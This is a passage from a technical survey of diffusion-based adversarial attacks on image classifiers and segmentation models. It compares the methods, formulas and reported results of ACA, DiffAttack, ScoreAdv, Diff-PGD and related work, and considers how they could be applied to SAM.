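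As an attack, it falls short. The training doesn't use SAM 2's gradients, and it always prefers the real photograph in a comparison, however well SAM 2 segments it. The fall in IoU also includes Grounding DINO's failures, because SAM 2 can't segment an animal that Grounding DINO has missed. Most importantly, the pictures are meant to be hard for people too, whereas an adversarial image in the sense used for SAM shows an animal that people see at once but SAM 2 fails to segment. When Karimi Monsefi and colleagues asked 94 participants in which of two pictures the animal was harder to find, the paper's score agreed with the majority 79% of the time.

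## Experiments on image classifiers

Most diffusion attacks target image classifiers, models that give a whole picture one label. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories such as "broccoli" and "forklift". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's top label is wrong, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the top label is one the attacker chose in advance. Some papers report the success rate, the share of pictures on which the attack works, and others report the classifier's remaining accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

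The attacks differ mainly in where the adversarial signal enters. Attackers can put it into the latent from which the generator starts, as ASAM does, into every denoising step, or into the embedding of a word in the description. They can also run PGD on the pixels and use the diffusion model only to keep the result natural. Whether a method moves an object by a few pixels hardly matters for a classifier, but it matters a great deal for SAM.

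### Changing the starting latent

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA). As in ASAM, the attacker captions and inverts the photograph, then alters the noise for ten rounds. In each round, the sampler produces a picture, the classifier labels it, and the attacker changes the noise to raise the classifier's loss. ACA also replaces the long chain of derivatives through the denoising steps with a constant.

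ACA differs from ASAM in having no ControlNet to hold objects in place and in letting each number in the noise change by up to 0.1, five times the limit stated in the ASAM paper. It uses momentum, so each step follows accumulated earlier gradients as well as the latest one. In an ablation, momentum made the images noticeably better at fooling other models, presumably because a direction that persists over several steps depends less on the peculiarities of any single gradient.

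The team attacked 1,000 images and tested them on ten undefended classifiers. Six were convolutional networks, which process a picture with small sliding filters, and four were transformers. The team used four of the ten in turn as the surrogate. Depending on the surrogate, ACA fooled it on 87.7% to 93.1% of the images and the other nine models on an average of 54.4% to 59.5%. Natural Color Fool (NCF), an earlier unrestricted attack that only changes colours, reached 35.4% to 41.9% on the other models. ACA's lead over NCF was largest when the surrogate and the target model had different architectures. When the surrogate was the convolutional network ResNet-50, 51.9% of ACA's images fooled the transformer Swin-B, compared with 19.8% of NCF's.

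The ACA experiments include a control that ASAM lacks, which tests the classifiers on photographs that have only been inverted and regenerated. The ten classifiers mislabelled 7.4% of these images, compared with 6.8% of the original photographs. Nearly all of ACA's success therefore comes from the search rather than from passing the images through Stable Diffusion.

The attack is slow, taking about two minutes per picture on a fast graphics card, compared with about ten seconds for NCF. It can also change the main subject of the picture. The team shows examples of this and suspects that BLIP-2 had described the photographs badly. If people would no longer recognise a strawberry in the altered picture, the classifier is right to change its label, but the attack still counts as a success when success is measured automatically. *SCOOTER* (2025) later had people judge images from ACA and from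 DiffAttack, the other main attack of this type.

#### Misleading the generator's attention

Chen, Chen and colleagues introduce DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. The attacker inverts only the last five of the sampler's 20 steps, so the starting latent is still recognisably the photograph. Diffusion models determine an image's layout early in denoising and its fine detail late, so starting late limits how much the attacker can change the layout. Inverting ten steps gave the search more freedom but distorted the images much more.

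Over 30 rounds, the attacker changes this latent to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L = 10\,L_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,L_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,L_{\text{structure}}$$

The first term is the surrogate classifier's loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the term makes the classifier more wrong. The second is the unusual one, and it concerns cross-attention, the mechanism through which Stable Diffusion relates words to places in the picture. At each location the network compares features of the image, $Q$, with features of the words, $K$, and computes

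$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The result gives every word a weight at every location. With the description "an image of bananas and a pineapple", the weights for "bananas" are high on the bananas and low elsewhere, so that plotting them gives a rough map of where the bananas are.

DiffAttack uses the name of the photograph's category as the description. It averages the attention maps over all denoising steps and makes their variance as small as possible:

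$$L_{\text{transfer}}=\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{Average}\left(A\right)\right)$$

Suppose a map has four locations with weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.3 and their variance is 0.12. If all four weights were 0.3, the variance would be zero, and the map would no longer show where the object is.

The team expects this to help transfer because an image that fools one classifier may depend on that classifier's quirks. Stable Diffusion learned to connect words with image regions from many captioned pictures, so it can serve as a second recognition model. An image that fools both should depend less on the quirks of either. Attackers often use several surrogates at once for the same reason, but here the second one is already in memory.

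The attention term is a clever idea, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the total improvement over ordinary pixel noise. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, pixel noise left the other ten classifiers with an average accuracy of 74.5%. Searching in the latent without a description lowered this to 70.0%, adding the category name lowered it to 66.5%, and adding the attention term lowered it to 65.4%. The attention term also raised the accuracy of Inception-v3 itself from 10.9% to 13.9%, so the attacker gave up some success on the known model for a slight gain on the unknown ones.

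Most of the benefit seems to come from the generator. Denoising removes the high-frequency speckle that PGD produces, which tends to be specific to the surrogate. The broader changes in texture or shape that remain are more likely to affect different classifiers in the same way.

#### Results with different surrogates

The team tested DiffAttack on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and 11 undefended classifiers, whose average accuracy on the originals was 89.4%. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy after the attack, in percent. The last column shows the result for the best of four attacks that add pixel noise of at most 16/255.

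| Surrogate | DiffAttack, on the surrogate | DiffAttack, on the other ten | Best capped attack, on the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| VGG-19 | 2.7 | 38.2 | 49.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 1.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.9 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.9 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| Swin-B | 9.9 | 38.8 | 40.6 |

DiffAttack transfers better than every capped attack with four of the six surrogates, and worse than the best capped attack with the other two. The choice of surrogate matters more than the choice between DiffAttack and the best capped attack. Switching the surrogate from Inception-v3 to ConvNeXt lowers the remaining accuracy by 43 points, while the largest gap between the two attacks is about 11 points. A single transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which surrogate was used.

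Results on more specialised pictures vary in the same way. On photographs of 200 bird species, images made against ResNet-50 lowered the average accuracy of two other models from about 78% to 18.0%, while images made against SENet154 lowered it only to 52.6%. NCF looked unusually strong on birds. The team found that this was because many of the species differ mainly in colour, so recolouring a bird can make it look like a different species even to a birdwatcher.

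DiffAttack's third term limits how much the picture's structure can change. Self-attention, which relates each location in the latent to all the others, captures the shapes in an image but little of their appearance. The attacker denoises both the altered latent and an unaltered copy, and penalises the squared difference between their self-attention maps.

DiffAttack's structural controls limit visible distortion but weaken the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack left the other models with 38.2% accuracy, while a combination of three pixel-noise techniques left them with 26.2% but distorted the images much more visibly. When the team removed the structural controls and allowed about as much distortion as the combination produced, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 25.5%, nearly 13 points lower than with the controls. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via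 Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats this conflict between visual consistency and attack strength as the central difficulty of diffusion attacks, and proposes handling the two in separate stages instead of combining them in one sum.

### Intervening at every denoising step

*AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, changes the image during sampling, whereas ACA and DiffAttack set up a latent before sampling starts. It starts from random noise and uses a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. After each denoising step, it runs a short PGD attack on the partly denoised image, and the next step smooths out whatever looks unnatural. The size limit on the PGD change is proportional to the amount of noise the diffusion model handles at that step, so the changes get smaller as the image gets clearer.

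Random noise would normally lead to a new picture. To keep the result close to a given photograph, AdvDiffuser first uses Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions on which a classifier's decision depends most. This gives a map $m$ with values from 0 to 1, high on the main object. At every step the attacker mixes the original photograph, with the appropriate amount of noise added, into the attacked picture:

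$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat{x}_{t-1}$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}$ is the noisy original, and $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the attacked picture. Where $m$ is 0.9, nine tenths of the value comes from the original. Most of the change is therefore in the background and the less important parts of the object.

AdvDiffuser takes gradients only through the classifier, not the diffusion model, so it avoids the long product of derivatives that ACA and ASAM approximate with a constant. But it needs many more gradients. On ImageNet, it runs 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD rounds in each, ending a step's rounds early once the classifier is wrong.

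The attack reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0.0% on 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, it reduced accuracy to 0.27%. The paper's caption labels the CIFAR-10 numbers as success rates, but they make sense only as remaining accuracy. The attacker had the target model's weights in all these experiments. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore showed that the method is a strong white-box attack, but not whether its images also fool other models.

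A related method, *AdvDiff* (2023), dispenses with PGD and steers the denoising itself towards pictures to which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, develop this approach further in work published at the AAAI conference in 2026. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a lion that a classifier labels "hamster". At each step the diffusion model, guided by the label "lion", produces a slightly cleaner picture $u$. The attacker then moves it a little towards "hamster", which gives $u'$:

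$$u'=u+s_a\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_u\log p(\text{hamster}\mid u)$$

Here $p(\text{hamster}\mid u)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to "hamster" given $u$, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at that step, and $s_a$ is the strength of the push, set to 0.3 in the experiments. The diffusion model keeps pulling the image back towards a lion while the attacker pushes it towards images that the classifier labels "hamster".

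If the attacker wants the result to resemble a particular photograph, ScoreAdv blends in the photograph's important regions, much as AdvDiffuser does. It finds these regions by masking parts of the image and measuring how the classifier's score changes, which avoids some instabilities of Grad-CAM. The attacker then adds noise to the finished picture again, adjusts that noise with another gradient from the classifier, and repeats the whole process, though three rounds were enough.

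One weakness of the design is that the classifier is applied to pictures that are still noisy, although it was trained on clean ones. Huang and Tang recognise this problem in the version of ScoreAdv that attacks face recognition, where they first estimate the clean picture and compute the gradient from that, but in the version for classifiers they use the noisy picture directly. The attack evidently still works, but some of the early gradients may contribute little.

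### Changing a word's embedding

*SD-NAE* leaves the noise alone and changes the description. The prompt might be "A high-quality image of cat". Stable Diffusion converts each word into a token embedding, a list of numbers, before a text encoder combines the words. The attacker changes only the embedding of "cat", from $e$ to $\hat{e}$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z,\hat{e})),\hat{y}\big)+\lambda R(\hat{e},e)$$

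where $G$ generates a picture from the fixed starting noise $z$, $f$ is the classifier, and $\hat{y}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. (For an untargeted attack, the first term becomes the negative of the loss on "cat".) The second term keeps the new embedding near the old one so that the picture still shows a cat. With only 20 small steps the embedding can't move far, so the experimenters could often set $\lambda$ to zero.

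The experiment used an undefended ResNet-50. The team started with 100 random ImageNet categories, kept the 25 for which the classifier recognised at least 90% of Stable Diffusion's ordinary images, and then chose ten with a clear meaning, including lion, candle and jellyfish. For each category they prepared 20 starting noises that produced images the classifier labelled correctly, giving 200 runs in total. A run counted as a success if any image generated during it fooled the classifier and, in the team's judgment, still showed the right object.

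The attack succeeded in 43.5% of runs. Changing the complete text embedding, after the encoder had combined the words, succeeded in 20%, and changing the noise in 10%. The team suggests that gradients don't pass well through the many denoising steps to the noise, and that changes to the complete text embedding get lost among meaningless filler tokens.

The low figure for noise is hard to reconcile with ACA, which fooled its surrogates about nine times in ten by changing noise. Step size could explain much of the difference. The word search used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, which moves each number by roughly 0.02 at most over 20 steps. That is a large change for a word embedding, whose numbers are usually tiny, but a small one for starting noise, whose numbers have a typical size of 1. If the team used the same rate for both, the noise search could move each number only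 about a fifth as far as ACA could. This matters for ASAM too, because its paper states a limit of 0.02 but its released code uses 0.2.

*SD-NAE* contains no test of transfer, but DiffAttack's team compared text and latent changes within their own framework. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, both worked about equally well on that model, reducing its accuracy to 13.4% and 13.9%. On the other ten models, accuracy was 80.1% with text changes and 65.4% with latent changes. Clean accuracy was 89.4%, so the text attack hardly transferred. The team's explanation is that a word affects the whole picture and gives the attacker little control over particular places.

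### Steering PGD with a diffusion model

Diff-PGD keeps the classic attack and adds a diffusion model to the loop. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, use SDEdit, which adds some noise to a picture and then denoises it. A light pass of this kind removes anything that looks unlike a photograph, including most PGD noise. The attacker therefore asks at each step what the classifier would make of the picture after such a pass:

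$$x_0^t=\mathrm{SDEdit}(x^t,K),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x^t}L(f(x_0^t),y)\right)\right)$$

The pass contains $K$ denoising steps, and $\eta$ is the step size. The only difference from ordinary PGD is that the classifier receives $x_0^t$ instead of $x^t$. A change that the diffusion model would remove does not increase the loss, so the search moves towards changes that survive denoising. These tend to be smooth and to follow the shapes in the picture.

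After ten steps of size 2/255, the attacker has two images. The first, $x^n$, obeys the pixel cap of 16/255 and looks somewhat noisy. The second, $x_0^n$, is the denoised version. It need not obey the cap exactly, but it looks more natural and is the only one of the two that comes close to a natural adversarial image.

The main experiments used three denoising steps on a 50-step schedule to keep backpropagation through the diffusion model manageable. Replacing the diffusion model's part of the gradient with a constant, as in ACA, halved the time and cut memory use by three quarters, and the success rate remained high.

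Xue and colleagues also describe a regional version, Diff-rPGD, which changes only the part of the image inside a user-supplied mask. At each denoising step, the method restores the original image outside the mask, which helps the altered region blend in. The team also printed small adversarial pictures, stuck them to objects and photographed the result with a phone. One, made from a picture of a green apple, caused a classifier to mislabel a computer mouse, and another, made from a picture of a cat, caused a backpack to be labeled a "Yorkshire terrier". These are individual demonstrations without a success rate.

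On 250 ImageNet photographs, Diff-PGD reached a high success rate against an undefended ResNet-50 after more than five steps. Images made against ResNet-50 also fooled four other ResNet variants more often than ordinary PGD images did. Because all four classifiers share the ResNet design, the result is weak evidence of how well the images would transfer to a transformer.

### Comparing transfer rates

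Huang and Tang tested several of these attacks on ten undefended ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images from the validation set. ScoreAdv fooled the surrogate on 97.6% of images when the surrogate was ResNet-50, 100% when it was VGG-19, 93.4% when it was Inception-v3 and 88.7% when it was ViT-B, a vision transformer. The table shows average success on the other nine models, in percent. S²I-FGSM is the strongest pixel-noise attack in the comparison.

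| Surrogate | PGD | S²I-FGSM | DiffAttack | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | ScoreAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 28.2 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| VGG-19 | 20.8 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 41.2 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 49.8 |
| ViT-B | 25.0 | 34.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 57.3 |

All four diffusion attacks transfer much better here than pixel noise. ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff depends heavily on two MLP-Mixer models. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv fooled these two on 85.7% and 75.0% of images. Without them, its average falls from 50.9% to 42.5%, and its lead over AdvDiff shrinks from about 7 points to under 3. In DiffAttack's tests, both Mixers were also among the three least accurate of the 11 classifiers on clean images. ScoreAdv's images from the three convolutional surrogates fooled ViT-B, whose architecture is closest to that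 of SAM's image encoder, only 33% to 40% of the time.

It isn't clear what counts as success in this table, but the transfer figures probably count any wrong label. Huang and Tang describe ScoreAdv as a targeted attack, which would mean that half of the images made the other models return one chosen label out of 1,000. That would be extraordinary, since DiffAttack reports weak targeted transfer for its own method and for every rival it was compared with.

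Reported success rates for the same attack also vary widely between papers. In the DiffAttack paper, the attack reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 24.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which is a success rate of at least 72% on the images that VGG-19 otherwise labels correctly. Huang and Tang measured a success rate of 51.2% for the same pair of models. The results for S²I-FGSM differ even more. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it came within two points of DiffAttack's average in the DiffAttack paper, but trails it by 17 points in the table above.

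The two experiments disagree on whether diffusion attacks transfer far better than good pixel noise or only slightly better. The teams used different images, partly different target models and probably different settings, but that hardly makes the gap less troubling. It would be unwise to assume that a figure such as 50% also holds for SAM.

### When the target returns a mask

An attacker only has to change one decision to fool a classifier. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.51 and "fox" 0.49, a small shift is enough. SAM's decoder produces a 256 by 256 grid of scores, or 65,536 separate decisions, and flipping a few hundred of them barely affects the IoU of a large object. An attack on SAM can also partly succeed, so an experimenter has to report the drop in IoU or choose a threshold for what counts as a failed mask.

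The usual loss makes this harder. For one pixel with score $s$ and correct value $y$, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the derivative of the binary cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}-y$$

SAM might give two pixels on an object scores of −4 and 2, missing the first and getting the second right. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss at these scores are −0.98 and −0.12, so the search puts about eight times as much weight on the pixel that SAM already misses, where lowering the score further doesn't change the mask. ASAM's Dice loss partly corrects for this because it depends on areas, but an attack copied from a classifier with cross-entropy alone would focus largely on pixels that SAM already misses.

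The prompt adds an input that classifiers don't have. An attacker who doesn't know where the user will click can choose a set of likely prompts $P_1,\dots,P_n$ and attack them together:

$$\max_\delta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(\psi(\phi(x_\delta),\varphi(P_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_\delta$ is the generated picture and $y_i$ is the correct mask for prompt $P_i$. Each additional prompt adds little computation, because all the prompts share one pass through SAM's encoder.

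The number of rounds matters more, because each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through SAM's large encoder. ACA needs ten gradients per picture, which is manageable, but AdvDiffuser can need up to 10,000 and ScoreAdv up to about 3,000. Attacks that intervene at every denoising step are therefore much less practical against SAM than their results on small classifiers suggest. Resolution makes the comparison worse still, since SAM's input has about 21 times as many pixels as DiffAttack's 224 by 224 pictures.

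The main difficulty in adapting these attacks to SAM is preserving the object's outline. Classifier attacks can use changes of shape to succeed, and *ACA* lists such changes among its method's strengths. In an attack on SAM, the object has to keep matching its original mask, so the attacker needs something like DiffAttack's structural controls. Those controls lower DiffAttack's transfer success on classifiers by 13 points, and they preserve the general layout but not the exact edge. *SD-NAE* is the least suitable starting point because its images vary in pose and viewing angle and correspond to no photograph, so someone would have to draw a new mask for each one.

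The methods that protect part of the picture are easier to adapt. AdvDiffuser's map of important regions is too coarse to follow an edge, but the true mask could replace it, which would leave the object intact and confine the attack to the background. Diff-rPGD already accepts a mask from the user, and it uses so few denoising steps that shapes can change only a little. DiffAttack's attention term might also be more useful against SAM than against classifiers, since a word's attention map is already a rough segmentation of the object it names. The term would need a word for whatever the user points at, which is hard to choose when the user clicks on part of a shirt, but SAM 3 users already type one.

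## Experiments on other segmentation models

Most segmentation models before SAM took no prompt and assigned every pixel to a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or sidewalk, a task called semantic segmentation. An attacker who redraws an image for such a model has the same trouble with outlines as one who attacks SAM, but doesn't have to guess where a user will click. Few experiments with these attacks use a diffusion model. Of the two most informative, one steers a generator with a segmentation model's loss, and the other replaces the surrogate with a diffusion model.

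### Steering a LiDAR generator

In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) generated LiDAR range images to fool CENet and RangeNet++, two networks that label the surroundings of a self-driving car. A range image represents one sweep of a laser scanner as a grid, here 64 pixels high and 1,024 wide, in which each pixel holds the distance to the surface in that direction. The only earlier diffusion attack on segmentation that the paper mentions works on 3D point clouds.

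Their generator is a latent diffusion model that turns random noise and a label map into a range image. The label map specifies which pixels should be road, car and so on, so it also serves as the correct answer. At each step, the sampler computes the next latent $z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1}$ as usual. The attacker decodes it, runs CENet on the result, and shifts the latent in the direction that makes CENet more wrong:

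$$z_{t-1}=z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2},\qquad g_t=\nabla_z\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(D(z)),\,y\big)\Big|_{z=z^{\text{ddim}}_{t-1}}$$

$D$ is the decoder, $f$ is CENet, $y$ is the label map, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy averaged over all labelled pixels. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps only its direction, so every shift has length $s$. The gradient passes through CENet and the decoder but not the diffusion network, so it avoids the long product of derivatives that ASAM replaces with a constant.

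ScoreAdv alters the image at every denoising step, whereas Bouras and colleagues by default start after the first half of the 50 steps, because the layout of the scene forms early and CENet was not trained on noisy images. Starting after a quarter of the steps made the attack stronger but the images less realistic, and waiting until the last quarter had the opposite effect.

Unlike ASAM, this experiment has a control for each adversarial image, generated from the same noise and label map but without guidance, so any difference between the two comes from the attack. The table shows how much mIoU fell relative to these controls across 1,024 images, with CENet as the surrogate. FRID measures how far the generated images are from real scans, based on a network's internal features. Lower is better, and the controls score 106.9.

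| Attack | Drop on CENet (%) | Drop on RangeNet++ (%) | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, $s=3$ | 25.7 | 18.7 | 98.6 |
| Guided, $s=6$ | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Guided, $s=10$ | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, cap 0.016 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 109.8 |
| FGSM, cap 0.120 | 63.2 | 77.5 | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, cap 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, cap 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |
| SegPGD, cap 0.120 | 98.0 | 69.9 | 133.4 |

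SegPGD adapts PGD to segmentation by shifting weight in the loss from pixels the model already gets wrong to those it still gets right. The guided attack uses ordinary cross-entropy, so it misses an easy improvement.

Bouras and colleagues emphasise the comparison between guidance at $s=6$ and SegPGD with a cap of 0.004. The two do similar damage to CENet and are about equally realistic by FRID, but the guided images do nearly twice as much damage to RangeNet++. This advantage depends on the choice of cap. At 0.016, SegPGD beats guidance at both $s=6$ and $s=10$ on all three measures. Even single-step FGSM at 0.016 does more damage to both networks than guidance at $s=6$, with nearly the same FRID. SegPGD was also at a disadvantage at 0.004 because its step size of 0.01 exceeded the cap, which prevented fine adjustments.

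The percentage drops are also relative to very low starting scores. On the control images, CENet's mIoU was only 9.19 out of 100 and RangeNet++'s was 18.91, because both networks had been trained on real scans and did badly on generated ones. CENet's 46.8% drop is therefore a fall from 9.2 to 4.9. Roads, cars and sidewalks account for more than four fifths of CENet's total score over the 19 classes, and most of the other classes were near zero before the attack. The experiment provides little evidence about how the attack would affect a network that was working well.

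The results for cars are the most interesting for SAM, which people mostly use to outline objects. Guidance at $s=10$ and SegPGD at 0.016 reduced RangeNet++'s average by about the same amount, but its IoU on cars fell from 68.5 to 16.6 with guidance and only to 58.0 with SegPGD. Guidance may be better at hiding objects from a network it wasn't designed for, or it may have moved the cars. Each pixel in a range image is a distance, so changing it moves a surface, and the average geometric distortion was 1.38 with guidance and 0.18 with SegPGD. A car covers few pixels in an image 64 pixels high, so a small displacement would reduce its IoU much more than a road's. Bouras and colleagues don't report checking whether the attacked scenes still match their label maps.

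They also show one targeted attack, meant to make the network label road as sidewalk. Of the pixels the network had labelled as road in the control, 35.8% became sidewalk, 13.1% became something else, and the rest stayed road.

That example illustrates a wider problem in applying these results to SAM. A network that labels an entire road as sidewalk gets an IoU of zero for roads, even if it draws the edge of the road perfectly. SAM can't make this kind of error because it assigns no classes, and such errors may account for an unknown part of the drop in the table.

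The method would be fairly easy to adapt. It needs one gradient from the segmentation model per guided step, or 25 per picture, which is practical even with SAM's large encoder. A ControlNet could replace the label map, and the attacker could start from an inverted photograph instead of random noise, though someone would still have to check the outlines.

### A diffusion model as the surrogate

An attacker usually needs a segmentation model to compute a gradient. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, obtain a similar gradient from a diffusion model that has only learned to generate pictures from masks. (This is a different team from the one that made ASAM.)

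Let $x$ be a picture and $y$ its true mask. The attacker wants to make the true mask improbable given the picture, that is, to lower $p(y\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)-\log p(x)$$

The attacker can change only the picture. The middle term doesn't depend on $x$, so it vanishes when we differentiate:

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

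The left side is what a segmentation surrogate would normally provide. The two terms on the right are known as the conditional and the unconditional score. Each one gives the direction in which a picture becomes more probable, with or without knowledge of the mask. A diffusion model estimates both, because the noise it predicts is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Substituting this gives

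$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x,t,\varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the noise the network predicts with the mask and the noise it predicts without it. Stable Diffusion amplifies the same difference, with a text description in place of the mask, to move a picture towards the description. The attack moves the picture away from the mask. In a picture of a moth on bark, for example, the mask is the moth's outline. The pixels where the two predictions differ carry evidence about the moth's position, and the attacker changes them to weaken that evidence.

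To get both predictions from one network, the team hid the mask in about a tenth of the training cases. The attack takes 30 steps. Each step adds 2/255 times the sign of the difference to the perturbation and caps the result at 8/255 in either direction. Because the network is built for noisy input, the team feeds it a separate copy that gets noisier as the attack proceeds, and adds only the capped perturbation to the original photograph.

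The result is therefore a photograph with faint noise, not an unrestricted image. The diffusion model helps the attacker choose the noise but doesn't redraw anything. The journal version of *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2026) describes the attack as guiding samples "away from the natural image manifold", whereas a natural adversarial image should stay close to it.

Removing the cap wouldn't make this a good natural attack either. If the diffusion model estimated the probabilities perfectly, the true mask could become improbable only if the image no longer supported it. People would then doubt the mask too, and a segmentation model would be right to return a different one. The cap prevents this by stopping the rule from erasing or moving the object.

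#### Camouflaged and conspicuous objects

The team tested the attack on five segmentation models with different encoders. These models were trained on different images than the diffusion model was, so the attacker shared neither their architecture nor their training data. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true masks before and after the attack, first for camouflaged objects and then for conspicuous ones.

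| Victim's encoder | Camouflaged, before | Camouflaged, after | Conspicuous, before | Conspicuous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.781 | 0.570 | 0.896 | 0.839 |
| PVTv2 | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.681 | 0.364 | 0.842 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.759 | 0.482 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| VGG | 0.644 | 0.270 | 0.811 | 0.636 |

The diffusion-based attack performed strongly on camouflaged objects. The team compared it with up to six transfer attacks that used a ViT or a ResNet-50 model as the surrogate. It reduced the correlation more than any of them whenever the victim's encoder differed from the surrogate's. On the ResNet-50 victim, for example, it lowered the correlation to 0.364, while the best of the other attacks with a ViT surrogate lowered it to 0.451. The other attacks could do much better when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, even though the two had trained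 on different images. One of them lowered the correlation on ResNet-50 to 0.071.

The attack was also stronger than competing attacks against a ResNet-50 model trained on FGSM images. If the attacker can query the victim model 100 times to choose the best stopping step, the correlation on the ordinary ResNet-50 falls further, from 0.364 to 0.323. SignHunter, which searches for a perturbation through queries alone, reached 0.088 but needed 10,000 queries per image.

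Conspicuous objects were much harder to attack. The correlation for the ViT model fell by only 0.057, compared with 0.211 for camouflaged objects. The training pictures may explain part of the difference, since the team had to combine several smaller collections for this task. But a clearly visible object also gives a segmentation model more evidence than 8/255 of noise can remove. SAM's encoder is also a vision transformer, and most objects people click on are easy to see, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide to the attack's effect on SAM.

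#### Many classes

On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes with 20 kinds of object, the attack was much less impressive. The victim, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 encoder, had a clean mIoU of 0.707. The diffusion-based attack lowered this to 0.572, compared with about 0.62 for PGD and SegPGD, which were computed on a PSPNet surrogate. But NAA, which attacks the surrogate's most important internal features, lowered it to 0.367. NAA was also the strongest attack on the other victims, including with a different surrogate.

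Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what they call the multi-peak problem. With two classes, object and background, each pixel has only one wrong label, so moving away from the right label means moving towards that one. With many classes, some of the many wrong labels are much easier to reach than others. A gradient from a segmentation model leads towards an easy one, but the diffusion scores come from a model of how pictures look, which has no direct connection to any classifier's mistakes.

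This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The PSPNet surrogate and the DeepLabV3+ victim both have ResNet encoders pretrained on ImageNet, which should help attacks on internal features transfer. The diffusion model for PASCAL VOC also trained for less than a quarter as many steps as the one for camouflaged objects. A two-class version of PASCAL VOC with the same models would have separated these causes.

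If the explanation is right, it's mildly encouraging for an attack on SAM, because SAM decides only whether each pixel belongs to the indicated object. Ambiguous clicks would complicate the attack, because the diffusion model would have to learn from masks of wholes, parts and subparts, and the attacker would have to guess which one the user meant. The attack also needs the true mask of every picture, though SAM's own mask for the clean photograph would often be good enough.

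### Hard medical images

In medicine, diffusion attacks often target classifiers. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that its attack reduces diagnostic accuracy more than FGSM or PGD on three architectures, while keeping the main anatomy intact. With medical segmentation models, researchers mostly want difficult images for training, so they tend to focus more on how much the model improves afterwards than on how much the images degrade its segmentations.

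In *Uncertainty-aware Diffusion-based Adversarial Attack for Realistic Colonoscopy Image Synthesis*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues first generate a mask of a polyp, a growth in the bowel, and then a colonoscopy picture to fit it. They attack the picture with ten rounds of Diff-PGD. Their useful addition is a weight for each pixel, which is highest where the segmentation model's score is near zero and falls to about 14% of the maximum at scores of 4 and −4. The attack therefore concentrates on undecided pixels, usually along the polyp's edge, where a small change in score can alter the mask. The weighting would carry over directly to SAM, whose masks also consist of the pixels that score above zero. However, the loss counts only pixels inside the polyp, so the attacker can shrink the mask but gains nothing from extending it beyond the polyp.

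The attack contributed little to training. On one dataset, a U-Net trained with generated pictures reached an mIoU of 92.66 without an attack, 92.68 with Diff-PGD without the weights, and 93.10 with Diff-PGD and the weights. The test set had only about 100 pictures, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues don't report the U-Net's accuracy on the attacked pictures.

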